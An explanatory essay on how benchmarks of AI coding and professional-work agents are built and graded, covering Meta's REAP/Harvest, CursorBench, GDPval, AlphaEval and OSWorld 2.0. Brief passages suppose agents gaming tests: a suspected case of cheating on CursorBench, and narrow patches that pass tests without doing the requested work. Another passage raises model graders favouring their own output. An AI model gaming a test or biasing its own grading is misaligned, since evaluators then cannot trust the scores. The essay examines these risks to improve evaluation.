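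Splitting the requests gives an alignment score of 59.6 against the longer sessions. Adding the questions at random positions raises it to 77.1, and searching for the best number and placement of questions raises it only slightly further, to 77.8. An earlier version with 64 tasks scored at most 45.6 against SWE-chat. The two versions use different tasks and questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but matching one group of users well doesn't guarantee matching another.

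### The pilot: twice the cost, no clear change in success

Slinko and colleagues then tested whether splitting a request across several messages affects results. They ran four models on the 700 tasks, three times each, with the request either in one message or split into three. Splitting roughly doubled the cost. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than the difference between repeated runs. The researchers did no significance tests, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

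Splitting a request also meant rewriting it, and the rewriting alone could have changed the difficulty. To check, they ran three of the models once with the three rewritten parts joined into a single message. Comparing this with the original request shows the effect of the rewriting, and comparing it with the split version shows the effect of receiving the parts one at a time.

It isn't very surprising that success held steady, since the agent has received every requirement by the last message and the tests run on the finished code. Kim and colleagues removed information instead, and success fell for all seven of their models, by 6.4 points on average. When they tested the changes separately on four models, a more casual style made little difference, but leaving the desired behavior out of a bug report lowered success by 8 points. Removing information also moved MiMo V2.5 Pro from fourth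 place to second, although it was only half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus.

Some of that drop may be false rejections. If a request no longer specifies the correct behavior, an agent can make a reasonable choice that fails tests written for the full request. A real user could correct it. Baumann and colleagues estimate that users correct, reject or interrupt the agent about half the time, while Claude Code stops to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Neither experiment captures these interactions, because the user's messages are fixed in advance. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from donated sessions, uses a simulated user who can respond to what the agent does, but two trials of the same task may contain different messages.

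### Should benchmarks match their users?

A test of one capability, such as fixing difficult bugs, doesn't need to match the mix of tasks that users ask for. But a claim that an agent "solves 67% of developers' requests" has to be based on a test with that mix, and SWE-Bench Pro can't support such a claim.

It is still unknown how wrong the claim would be. The mix matters only if agents do better on some types of request than on others. Slinko and colleagues measured success on just one of the types that SWE-Bench Pro lacks, questions about the project's code. The four models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of these correctly, as graded by a model that compared their answers with the reference. If agents are about as good at planning and review as at fixing bugs, the benchmark's lopsided mix matters little. The pilot doesn't settle this, because it changed how the requests arrived but not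 the code the agents had to write.

How often developers ask for something is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Requests to delete files may be rare, but a mistake in one can do more harm than a hundred badly explained functions. Choosing tasks to match real frequencies leaves almost no such requests in the evaluation, so Slinko and colleagues recommend testing them in a separate set with its own score.

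The biggest practical obstacle is grading. Slinko and colleagues could add questions about code because a script can show that an answer exists, but they know of no automatic way to check a plan or a code review. The types of request missing from coding benchmarks tend to be the ones that are hard to grade. Another approach is to build tasks from developers' sessions instead of starting from an existing benchmark. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a system that produced 242 self-contained tasks from 61 public projects by grouping related conversations and code changes. The requests come from real work, but somebody still has to decide what a correct result would have been.

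## Meta and Cursor: turning real coding sessions into test tasks

Meta and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, both build test tasks from sessions in which a developer asked a coding agent for a change and then merged the result into the company's code. Each session provides a real request and an answer that somebody accepted. Meta grades the tested agent's code by running software tests on it, while Cursor has other agents judge it.

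*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, April 2026) describes Meta's automatic pipeline. The pipeline turned sessions with one of Meta's coding assistants into a set of 132 tasks called Harvest. Meta can't release the tasks because they contain its private code.

### From a session to a task

Suppose a developer types "stop the uploader from retrying forever", and the assistant writes code that the developer merges. The assistant logs which of its code the developer accepted and kept in the final change. REAP uses these logs to link the request to the merged change. It discards any change that came from more than one conversation, since no single request would then describe everything the change does. Harvest also excludes conversations with more than one prompt. The single prompt becomes the task's instruction, word for word, and the merged change is the reference solution.

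The agent being tested shouldn't find the solution already in the code, so REAP takes the current codebase and undoes this one change, which makes the uploader retry forever again. Everything else stays as it is today, including work that other developers merged later.

REAP then looks for *fail-to-pass tests*, software tests that fail before a correct change and pass after it. A service in Meta's build system predicts which existing tests the changed files are likely to affect. The list is deliberately long and leaves out only tests that Meta has disabled or knows to be unreliable, and tests that did not pass the last time they ran.

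Before running any requests, REAP removes the unsuitable ones. It drops requests that cite the merged change by its number, because the agent could look up the answer with Meta's internal tools, which Meta can't switch off without disrupting normal work. It also drops automatic messages, such as a standard request to summarize a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorts each remaining request into one of 17 types, using only the first 4,000 characters of the message and none of the code. REAP keeps types that tests can check, such as bug fixes, features and refactoring, and removes requests to explain code, edit documentation or change only the user interface.

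Next, an agent built on the same model reads the merged change and the source of each candidate test, and removes unrelated tests. It keeps a test if the change modified it, if it runs the changed code directly or through other code, or if it is in the same or a closely related test file. It does not keep a test just because the name is similar.

Finally, REAP runs each surviving test three times with the change undone. The first two runs are warm-ups, because early runs in Meta's build system often fail for reasons unrelated to the code. A test counts as fail-to-pass if the third run fails and its log shows no known infrastructure error. To check that the test passes with the change in place, REAP uses the test's last result on the current codebase.

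Since only the third run counts, an unreliable test can qualify by chance. Suppose 20 unrelated tests each fail at random 5% of the time. The chance that at least one fails on its third run is 64%. If that test became the task's only grader, an agent that did nothing would pass 95% of the time. Most Harvest tasks have just one or two fail-to-pass tests, so there is often no other test to catch the error. Removing unrelated tests beforehand makes this much less likely. REAP could also require a test to fail all three runs. Genuine fail-to-pass tests would still qualify, since they fail every time until somebody makes the change.

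Filtering first also gave Jha and colleagues more tasks, 132 compared with 108 when they ran the tests first. This is probably because infrastructure failures eliminate fewer tasks when there are fewer tests to run.

### Why Meta has to keep collecting tasks

An evaluator using a small public project can usually restore an old version of the code and run the old tests on it. Meta keeps its code in one enormous shared repository, and the tools around it support old versions only for a limited time. Code search covers only recent versions, compilers and command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some of the build system's indexes last only days or weeks. REAP therefore undoes old changes in the current code instead of restoring the old version.

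That works only if nobody has since rewritten the same lines. If 5% of the remaining tasks became unusable this way each week, about half of the set would be gone after 13 weeks. Meta therefore collects new tasks periodically, and models are also less likely to have seen these in training. The researchers consider it impractical at Meta's pace to check each new batch by hand, as 90 software engineers did for the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

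Undoing a change can also leave traces of the solution. Jha and colleagues warn that a tool showing the agent its local changes might reveal the undo itself, which is the solution in reverse. Code merged later might also give hints, for example by mentioning a setting that the original change introduced.

### How reliable the filters are

To check the filters, two people independently judged a sample of requests and tests, then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. They initially agreed 85% of the time on whether tests could check a request, and the model matched their consensus 87% of the time. They initially agreed only 70% of the time on whether a test was relevant to a change, and the model matched their consensus 86% of the time.

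The people's percentages measure how often they agreed with each other, while the model's measure how often it matched their consensus, so they don't show that the model is better. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the consensus matches one person's answer. If they agreed on 70% of the tests and kept those verdicts, each person matched the consensus on 85% on average (the 70%, plus half of the other 30%), about the same as the model's 86%. On requests, the same calculation gives 92.5% for the average person, so the model was somewhat worse.

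An earlier version of the paper, which called the benchmark ProdCodeBench, reported agreement of 97% on 30 requests and 80% on 15 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from about 55% to 93% because there were so few tests. The model and the people disagreed on one request, which described a possible bug after a recent change but didn't ask for a fix. The model labeled it a bug fix, while the people thought the developer was only investigating. JetBrains had to make a similar judgment about developers who paste an error trace and write nothing else.

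The errors also vary by task type. The relevance filter keeps about 84% of feature requests but only about 60% of tasks that remove unused code, because deleting such code rarely makes a failing test pass. An evaluator could partly correct for this by weighting each surviving removal task by 1/0.60 ≈ 1.67 and each surviving feature task by 1/0.84 ≈ 1.19. This correction has the same limits as reweighting a coding benchmark by task type.

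### Five models on 132 tasks

Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each. The models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most, and the top three models were within about one percentage point of each other.

For a score of 58% on 132 tasks, the 95% margin from the choice of tasks is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 132) = 8.4 percentage points

so the top score is compatible with anything from about 50% to 67%. Running each task three times narrows this somewhat. If the tasks' success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the margin would be about 6 points.

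The paper shows the range of each model's scores over its three runs, and the ranges of the top three overlap. These ranges reflect only chance variation between runs, so they can't replace the sampling margin. Both are reasons to treat the top three as tied. Sampling alone can't explain the 15-point gap between the best and worst models, since the margin on the difference would be only about 12 points even with two independent samples of 132 tasks.

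Meta also uses Harvest to compare harnesses. Models solved more tasks in a harness with the tools of a full code editor than in a basic one, and the gap between models shrank. GPT-5.1 Codex spent 48.5% of its tool calls searching files in the basic harness and 11.6% in the fuller one, where it checked its changes more often. Files explaining the company's conventions helped most in the basic harness.

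The best model failed 42% of the tasks, which is surprising because each had already led to merged code after a single prompt. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that AI had written every character of about 65% of the merged changes. So a production agent had already done most of these tasks without a person editing its code.

Chance accounts for some of the failures. The new agent may also lack something the original one had, such as the unsaved or unmerged changes on the developer's machine, which Harvest currently leaves out and Jha and colleagues plan to restore. Some tests may fit only the merged solution and reject other correct ones, a problem that appeared earlier in the SWE-bench benchmarks. Somebody would have to read the failed trials to find out how much each cause matters.

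The researchers acknowledge that a narrow patch could also pass the tests without doing what the developer wanted, though they expect this to be rare.

### What accepted work leaves out

REAP began with tens of thousands of merged changes, so around 1% or fewer became tasks. For each one that remained, the developer wrote one prompt, the request was clear enough to test, an existing test detected the change, and the developer accepted the result. Jha and colleagues say that this selection probably favors cleaner, better-specified tasks. They present Harvest as a sample of testable production work rather than of everything developers ask for.

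REAP's requirement that somebody merged the agent's code is its most serious restriction for measuring how often an agent succeeds. If the assistant failed and the developer gave up or wrote the code alone, there is no merged AI code to link to the request, so the tasks come only from the deployed agent's successes.

This can also make a comparison between agents unfair. Suppose the deployed agent and a rival each succeed on 600 of 1,000 requests, and both succeed on the same 450. If an evaluator builds a test from the deployed agent's 600 successes, the rival will pass 450 of them, or 75%, while the deployed agent would pass all of them if its results repeated exactly. The two agents have the same success rate on the original requests, but the test leaves out the 150 that only the rival can handle. An evaluator who sees only the 75% can conclude only that the rival would succeed on between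 45% and 85% of all 1,000 requests, because the test doesn't cover the other 400.

The bias is weaker in practice, because agents vary between trials and developers sometimes edit the code before merging it. It probably favors models related to the one that produced the original solution. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers described tasks with entirely AI-written code as self-consistency checks, which measure whether an agent can reproduce a solution that it or a related model wrote.

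Harvest is still useful for deciding whether a new model or harness can do work that the current assistant already does well. To estimate success on all requests, an evaluator would also need to include some of the assistant's failures. The evaluator could look for sessions that a developer abandoned and use the code the developer later wrote by hand as the reference solution. This takes more work because the logs no longer show which change belongs to which request, and some abandoned requests never led to any code. The evaluator could at least count the sessions lost at each step to show how much of the real work the score leaves out.

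### CursorBench: short requests, graded by agents

Cursor starts similarly. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain describes a tool called Cursor Blame that traces committed code back to the request that produced it. The evaluator can then use the request as the task and the committed code as the reference solution. The sessions come from Cursor's own engineers, and much of the code is private. Requests that led to no committed code are missing here too, and Cursor's engineers may use agents differently from its customers.

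CursorBench tasks are much larger than Harvest's. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces one of the company's own models, reports that the median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Harvest's median is close to SWE-bench's. The difficulty of a test built from real sessions therefore depends heavily on which sessions the evaluator keeps.

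Cursor also keeps the ambiguity that REAP filters out. Its median request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. In one of the report's examples, the agent has to find most of the information itself. A program was supposed to try a job up to three times. The second and third attempts succeeded, but the program still reported a failure. The developer described this in a sentence or two, pointed to the code and the logs, and asked for a fix.

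The code was fine, but a tool that converts newer JavaScript into an older form had a bug. The converted code never cleared the error from the first attempt, so the error came back after later attempts had succeeded. The logs also contained unrelated warnings that could mislead the agent. Presumably an agent could solve the problem by updating the conversion tool or by rewriting the line that triggered the bug.

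Other tasks test whether the agent understands the request. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cursor's use of a Claude model, describes a task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the agent has to notice that the user is blaming the wrong part of the program.

Jain says Cursor uses agents as graders because short requests allow many valid solutions. An agent can accept an unanticipated solution that a fixed test may reject. But it may also accept a fix that doesn't work because the explanation is convincing. Jain gives no error rates for these graders, so we can't tell how often this happens. Language models did poorly when they judged customer-service trials by reading the trajectory, but that result doesn't apply directly to graders that can inspect or run code, because they have more evidence. To measure its graders' error rates, Cursor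 would need a sample of trials that people had graded independently, like the one Meta used to check its filters.

Cursor's staff do read some trajectories. According to Anthropic, when Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9%, the team suspected it might be cheating, looked at its work on the hardest tasks, and concluded that the solutions were real. Checking only surprisingly high scores can uncover false acceptances, but false rejections stay hidden unless somebody also reads the failures.

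### What refreshing a test does to its scores

Jain says Cursor refreshes its tasks every few months to follow changes in how developers use agents. Version 3.0 covered edits, refactoring and bug fixes. Version 3.1 added planning, code review and questions about the codebase, which coding benchmarks usually lack. These tasks often leave no committed code to trace, so Cursor probably collected them in another way. Version 4.0 added longer tasks, including investigations and the management of long-running jobs.

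The changes can make scores from different versions impossible to compare. Composer 2.5, one of Cursor's own models, scored 63.2% on version 3.1 but 27.7% on version 4.0 because the test had become much harder. Similarly, Fable 5's 72.9% on an earlier version doesn't mean it's better than the newer Fable 5.2, which scores 61.3% on the current version, 4.1.

Even a small update matters. For version 4.1, Cursor modified the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. The two leaderboards have 37 combinations of model and effort setting in common, and their scores changed by between −4.9 and +3.6 points. Some examples are:

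| Model and effort setting | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, max | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5, max | 55.5% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 46.3% | 48.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 39.2% | 34.3% |

Gemini 4 Argon moved from behind Sonnet 5.5 to ahead of it. All eight models that appear in both versions lost points at low effort, but five gained points at their highest effort setting. This pattern would make sense if the modified tasks were slightly harder and the longer time limit mainly helped agents that work slowly. Chance could also explain part of it.

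Cursor warns that small differences in scores may not be statistically meaningful. Its leaderboard gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error, so readers can't tell what counts as small. If there were 200 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 60% would be about 7 points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place on version 4.1.

To track progress across versions, an evaluator can keep some tasks unchanged and report their scores separately, as Jha and colleagues recommend for Harvest. These shared tasks will eventually become too easy or stop working, so the evaluator has to replace them gradually. The evaluator can also run an old model on each new version. This shows how much better newer models do on the same tasks, but it doesn't convert a score on one version into a score on another.

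### Comparing the test with live use

A company with many users can check whether its test predicts what happens when people use an agent. The usual method is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the agent and compares the results. Random assignment matters because developers who choose an expensive model may be working on harder problems.

Jain says Cursor tracks several signs of whether an agent helped, covering both its output quality and its interactions with developers. Cursor looks for signs that move together instead of relying on a single one. In one experiment, it removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by its meaning. The tool mattered most for certain kinds of work, such as answering questions about large codebases. Live experiments can also reveal when developers dislike using an agent even though its code satisfies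 the grader.

According to Jain, CursorBench ranks models more like these live measures do than public benchmarks do. One way to quantify such agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

This is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and live use ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four models are off by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 0.8. Two unrelated rankings of five models would agree at least this well about 7% of the time, so even a ρ this high could be due to chance.

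Jain shows the comparison in a chart without defining the live measures, so outsiders can't check it. The measures are also only proxies for correctness, since developers may keep code with a bug they haven't noticed. A test's results could therefore match live use and still be wrong about whether the code is correct.

A test set is useful even if live results are the real goal. Jha and colleagues point out that A/B tests take weeks and expose users to agents that may be worse. They also need a lot of data. A company needs about 9,300 sessions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 62% in the share of successful sessions, at the 5% significance level. It can instead run a new agent in the background on real requests without showing users the output, but the code and services keep changing, so it can't repeat the comparison under the same conditions.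 A fixed set of tasks is quicker to run and repeatable, so a company can use it to choose which agents to test live.

### Cursor also sells models that it ranks

CursorBench began as an internal quality check. Cursor now also uses it in marketing, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), an essay about the benchmark. Cursor sells its own Composer models, but Anthropic calls it "unusually neutral" because its editor supports every major frontier model. Anthropic made the remark in an article promoting a model that had just set a record on CursorBench. Verdict reported that SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026.

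The published rankings don't show obvious favoritism. Composer 2.5 came 73rd out of 81 entries on version 4.0, and the best Grok entry is 22nd out of 53 on version 4.1. But there could still be a subtler advantage, because Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own harness on tasks meant to resemble real Cursor sessions, and tracked its CursorBench performance during training. That is a sensible way to improve a product, but a rival's model trained for another harness may do worse on CursorBench than elsewhere. Cursor also decides which models to list, and Composer 2.5 doesn't appear on version 4.1.

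CursorBench scores have little outside confirmation. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, also publishes them, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so a matching score on both sites is not additional evidence that the score is right.

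## GDPval and AlphaEval: professional work judged by experts

Meta and Cursor can build test tasks from logged sessions because developers already use their agents. An evaluator testing agents on the work of lawyers or nurses usually has no such logs and must get the tasks some other way. Grading is harder too, because no software test can decide whether a legal memo or a slide deck is good. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark starts from statistics on the US economy and grades an agent's work by comparing it with a professional's. AlphaEval starts from the needs of seven companies and grades mostly with written criteria and scripts.

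### GDPval: from the economy to 1,320 tasks

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they took up to five occupations, choosing those with the highest total pay among the mostly digital ones. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its duties were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The duties came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and GPT-4o labeled each one as digital or not.

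Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task contains a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional made. At least three people reviewed each task, including one from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation. The median public task takes a professional five hours.

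Every occupation has 30 tasks, regardless of its total pay, which is $477 billion a year for general and operations managers and $1.8 billion for concierges. The ten occupations in real estate and information account for 23% of the tasks and about 3% of the pay. So the overall score is an average over occupations and doesn't estimate the share of economic activity that an agent could handle. An evaluator could reweight the results by pay, but would have only five public tasks per occupation to estimate each success rate.

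The tasks within each occupation aren't a random sample either. The professionals matched their requests to O*NET duties to spread them out, but the public tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 listed duties (14%). They do cover 26 of O*NET's 41 broader work activities.

### AlphaEval: from seven companies to 94 tasks

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *AlphaEval* from work that companies already needed done. They looked for partners that would share anonymized data and that either used AI agents in their core business or had daily work suited to agents. They then met with each partner at least weekly for about a month to find out what the task involved. A company that handles clinical trial data first said it needed to convert Word documents into JSON, a structured data format. The meetings showed that the full job was to identify the phases of the trial, extract the rules that trigger each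 step, match them to the fields of a form, and check the constraints.

The researchers and the company next agreed on a part of the work that could stand alone as a task, and the company's experts supplied or checked the correct result. Often the correct result wasn't written down, so they took it from a decision the company had made, such as which applicants to invite to interview. The company delivered each task in a standard package containing the instruction, the input files, settings such as a time limit, and a grading script. The instruction stayed as vague as the original request. Finally, the researchers ran strong agents on the tasks and revised the tasks with the company, usually in three or four rounds.

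AlphaEval has 94 tasks in six domains named after O*NET categories. The tasks came from only seven companies, so most domains probably depend on one company's work. The "human resources" score, for example, may measure how well agents reproduce one firm's hiring decisions.

### Who can write a good task

Researchers at XLANG Lab tried four sources of tasks for *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long jobs in desktop and web software. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of annotators the lab had trained. The annotators learned each field from video tutorials, documentation and the software itself, then took ideas from online forums and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were too expensive to use widely.

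Questionnaires were quick to send out but yielded few usable tasks. Respondents found it hard to judge how complex a task should be, and they rarely answered follow-up questions about missing context. Language models proposed many tasks, but these had unrealistic files, unrelated steps strung together, and success criteria that didn't allow for other valid solutions.

The people who know a job best may not write usable tasks for it without a lot of help. OpenAI dealt with this by paying and training its professionals and repeatedly reviewing their work. Using a small group of annotators is cheaper, but the tasks reflect what the group knows or can learn. More than 40% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks are in research, education and creative production, which may have more to do with the annotators than with how people use computers.

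None of the three benchmarks has a full list of work tasks from which to draw a random sample, so a margin of error can't show how much their tasks differ from the work people do. The benchmarks can be said to cover many kinds of work, but not to include them in the right proportions.

### Comparing an agent's work with a professional's

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a results page from a firm that tests AI models, reprints one of the public GDPval tasks. The task is to make a stage plot, a one-page diagram showing how a concert venue should set up for a five-piece band. The request specifies who sings, who listens through earphones, and where the drummer's loudspeaker should stand. Many diagrams would be acceptable, so it would make little sense to check for an exact match with the professional's version.

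GDPval instead compares the model's work with that version. Another professional from the same occupation sees the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt every public task three times and had three experts grade each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task for each model. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was as good as the professional's or better. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also has a score that counts only wins, so readers need to check which score they are reading.

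The comparison wasn't completely blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Work that loses the comparison may still be usable. Other experts reviewed tasks GPT-5 had lost. In about half of their ratings, they called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 29% bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. In the remaining 23%, they preferred GPT-5's version. A win doesn't guarantee usable work, because the professional's version might also have been poor.

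The win rate does help to answer whether it saves time to let an agent try first. Suppose a professional takes R minutes to review the agent's work and H minutes to do the task, and redoes the task whenever the agent's version loses. If w is the win rate, and the few minutes the agent needs are ignored, then

average time = R + (1 − w) × H

This is less than H only when w is greater than R/H. Patwardhan and colleagues found that review took 109 minutes on average and the task took 404, so the threshold is 27%. By their calculation, GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, would make professionals 1.12 times as fast, while GPT-4o, with 12.5%, would slow them down. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which can be much larger than the benefit of the time saved.

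### Rubrics and mixed graders

AlphaEval has no professional's version to beat. Its graders check each deliverable against fixed criteria, and the type of check depends on the domain:

| Domain | Tasks | Example | Main check | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 11 | Choose candidates to interview | Match with the real shortlist | 38.9 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | Write a market report | Language model with a rubric | 70.4 |
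| Procurement and operations | 23 | Find the cheapest parts that meet the requirements | Script that checks requirements and cost | 88.1 |
| Software engineering | 11 | Build a mobile app | Automated test of the interface | 71.0 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | Calculate visit dates in a clinical trial | Numerical checks and a language model | 50.1 |
| Technology research | 11 | Report on AI startups | Language model with a rubric | 76.4 |

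A *rubric* is a written list of criteria by which a person or a model judges a result. Every AlphaEval task combines at least two kinds of check. If e is the result of a check, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the company's experts gave it, then

task score = sum of w × e over all checks

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose a market report earns 1.0 for its structure (weight 0.3), 0.5 for its estimate of market size (0.4) and 0.8 for its analysis of competitors (0.3). Its score is 0.74, although a client who needed the market size might find the report useless.

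### One task from instruction to verdict

In one AlphaEval task, the agent has to choose six of 24 applicants to interview for an AI research internship. It receives the job description, the department's hiring criteria and the résumés, some of them as images. The criteria range from ones that are easy to check, such as at least one internship longer than three months, to harder ones, such as a passion for cutting-edge technology. The agent has ten minutes to write the IDs of its six candidates to a file.

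A script then compares the agent's choices with the company's actual shortlist. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's choices that are on the shortlist, and recall (R) is the share of the shortlist that the agent chose. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If both lists have six names, precision, recall and F1 all equal the number of matches divided by six. The pass mark is an F1 of 0.6, so the agent passes with four matches (0.67) and fails with three (0.5).

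An agent that picked six applicants at random would get 1.5 matches on average, for an F1 of 0.25, and would pass about 2% of the time. AlphaEval's human resources scores look even weaker by comparison, with a best of 38.9 and an average of 30.0 over all the agents tested. If the other ten tasks have similar proportions and also use F1 as the score, guessing would score about 25.

The agents may be bad at judging applicants, but the shortlist may also be a poor standard. Another recruiter at the company who picked only three of the same six people would fail the task too. Lu and colleagues give no score for human recruiters, so we can't tell how much each explanation matters.

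### How often the graders agree

To measure agreement on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71% between pairs of experts, and 66% between the experts and an automatic grader built on GPT-5. Two graders who flipped coins would average about 50%, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the automatic grader was 16 points above.

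To see what this does to a score, ignore ties and suppose that each comparison has a right verdict, which each expert finds with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 71% gives q = 0.82, so experts have false rejection and false acceptance rates of about 18% each. The measured win rate is then 0.18 + 0.65 × the true win rate. If one agent truly beats the professionals 60% of the time and another 50%, the experts will measure win rates of about 56.5% and 50%. By the same reasoning, the automatic grader is right about 75% of the time, which shrinks the ten-point gap to about five points.

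Smaller gaps take more comparisons to detect. With a perfect grader, an evaluator would need about 390 comparisons per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap at the 5% significance level. The number rises to about 930 with one expert per comparison and about 1,600 with the automatic grader. GDPval has 220 public tasks, and having several experts grade each one averages out their random disagreements but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

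Extra graders also can't correct a bias they share. GDPval's automatic grader agreed less with the experts on output from the more capable OpenAI models, possibly because language models tend to favor their own output. Some comparisons may have no right verdict. If one expert cares more about accuracy and another about layout, they can disagree without either being wrong.

Agreement was higher on AlphaEval, where graders decide whether a deliverable meets one specific criterion. Two experts agreed on 84.7% of 1,000 such decisions. The automatic judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the stricter expert on 85.0% and with the more lenient one on 89.7%. To remove agreement by chance, Lu and colleagues use Cohen's kappa:

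κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

AlphaEval's two experts had a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.69. Assuming chance agreement of 50%, κ for GDPval's experts is about 0.42. It is easier to agree on narrow questions than on which of two reports is better. High agreement shows that graders apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

### Results at release and now

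When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work matched or beat the professionals' in 47.6% of comparisons. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. Arora (2025) discusses this result alongside sample tasks in *GDPval*.

The main results from late 2026 no longer use the professionals as the standard. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the firm runs each agent once on the 220 public tasks and has a panel of language models compare the agents' deliverables in pairs. The outcome is an Elo rating, as in chess. If one agent is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins is

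1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The three highest-rated agents are Claude Opus 5.5 (1866), Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856), each with a margin of error of about 26 points. A ten-point lead means winning about 51.4% of comparisons, so the three are effectively tied. The ratings are useful for ranking agents, but they don't measure how often the best ones now match a professional.

When AlphaEval was released in April 2026, its best configuration was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which averaged 64.41 out of 100 across the six domains. The same model scored 61.85 in Cursor, 61.31 in GitHub Copilot and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. The best configuration's score had a standard deviation of 1.83 points over three runs. Lu and colleagues present this as the 95% margin of error, but the usual formula for the average of three runs gives 4.30 × 1.83/√3, or 4.5 points. The top three configurations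 are therefore too close to rank.

Opus 4.6 was also the automatic judge, which may have raised its own scores. That can't fully explain its lead, because it also came first in procurement, where a script does most of the grading. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so current agents would probably score higher.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have also risen. At release, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit for partly finished tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports a partial-credit score of 72.6%, though only on tasks that work without internet access.

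### Are jobs a good guide to what people delegate?

O*NET describes what people do in their jobs, but they may give an agent different work. A lawyer might ask for a contract summary many times a day and never ask for the full memo that a GDPval task requires. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that usage data are a lagging indicator. They want to measure what AI models can do before companies adopt them widely, including in fields where few people use AI yet. This is a good reason not to base tasks on current use, but GDPval therefore can't estimate how often agents satisfy their current users.

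GDPval doesn't cover whole jobs either. It leaves out physical work and tasks that require conversations with other people, personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Registered nurses are among the 44 occupations, but a high score on their tasks would mean only that an agent can do some of a nurse's paperwork.

AlphaEval's tasks are closer to what people delegate to agents, since many come from companies that sell agents' work to customers. But the companies had to agree to share their material, and Lu and colleagues say that partners were cautious about revealing what they consider good work.

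### When the request leaves things out

The experts who graded GDPval rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. In real work, though, a technician would have to ask the band who uses earphones before drawing the stage plot. Xu and colleagues use the term *work openness* for how much an agent has to find out for itself before and during a task. GDPval's tasks are low in openness, which Patwardhan and colleagues list as a limitation. To test the effect, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests and had trouble working out the missing context.

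Lu and colleagues deliberately keep requests vague because they think removing all the ambiguity would remove what makes the work difficult. But graders may then reject a reasonable interpretation. Anthropic's requirement that two experts independently reach the same verdict would probably rule out some of these tasks, including the choice of interns.

As a useful compromise, OSWorld 2.0 deliberately leaves information out of some tasks and lets the agent ask a simulated user who knows only certain facts about the task. The agent can then succeed by asking the right question instead of guessing what the evaluator had in mind.

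### What a rubric can miss

A client who reads the whole report may notice errors that the rubric's writers didn't think to check for. Lu and colleagues found market reports that estimated a market at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. Each section looked plausible alone, so a rubric without a criterion for consistency could pass both.

Good work can also fail a rubric. One technology research task asked about a method for training models to use tools, and its rubric called for citing three particular papers. The best agent wrote a survey that cited related papers instead. Lu and colleagues say the survey showed real understanding of the field, but they count the missing papers as a failure of search. A client who needed those three papers would agree, but one who wanted an overview might have been satisfied.

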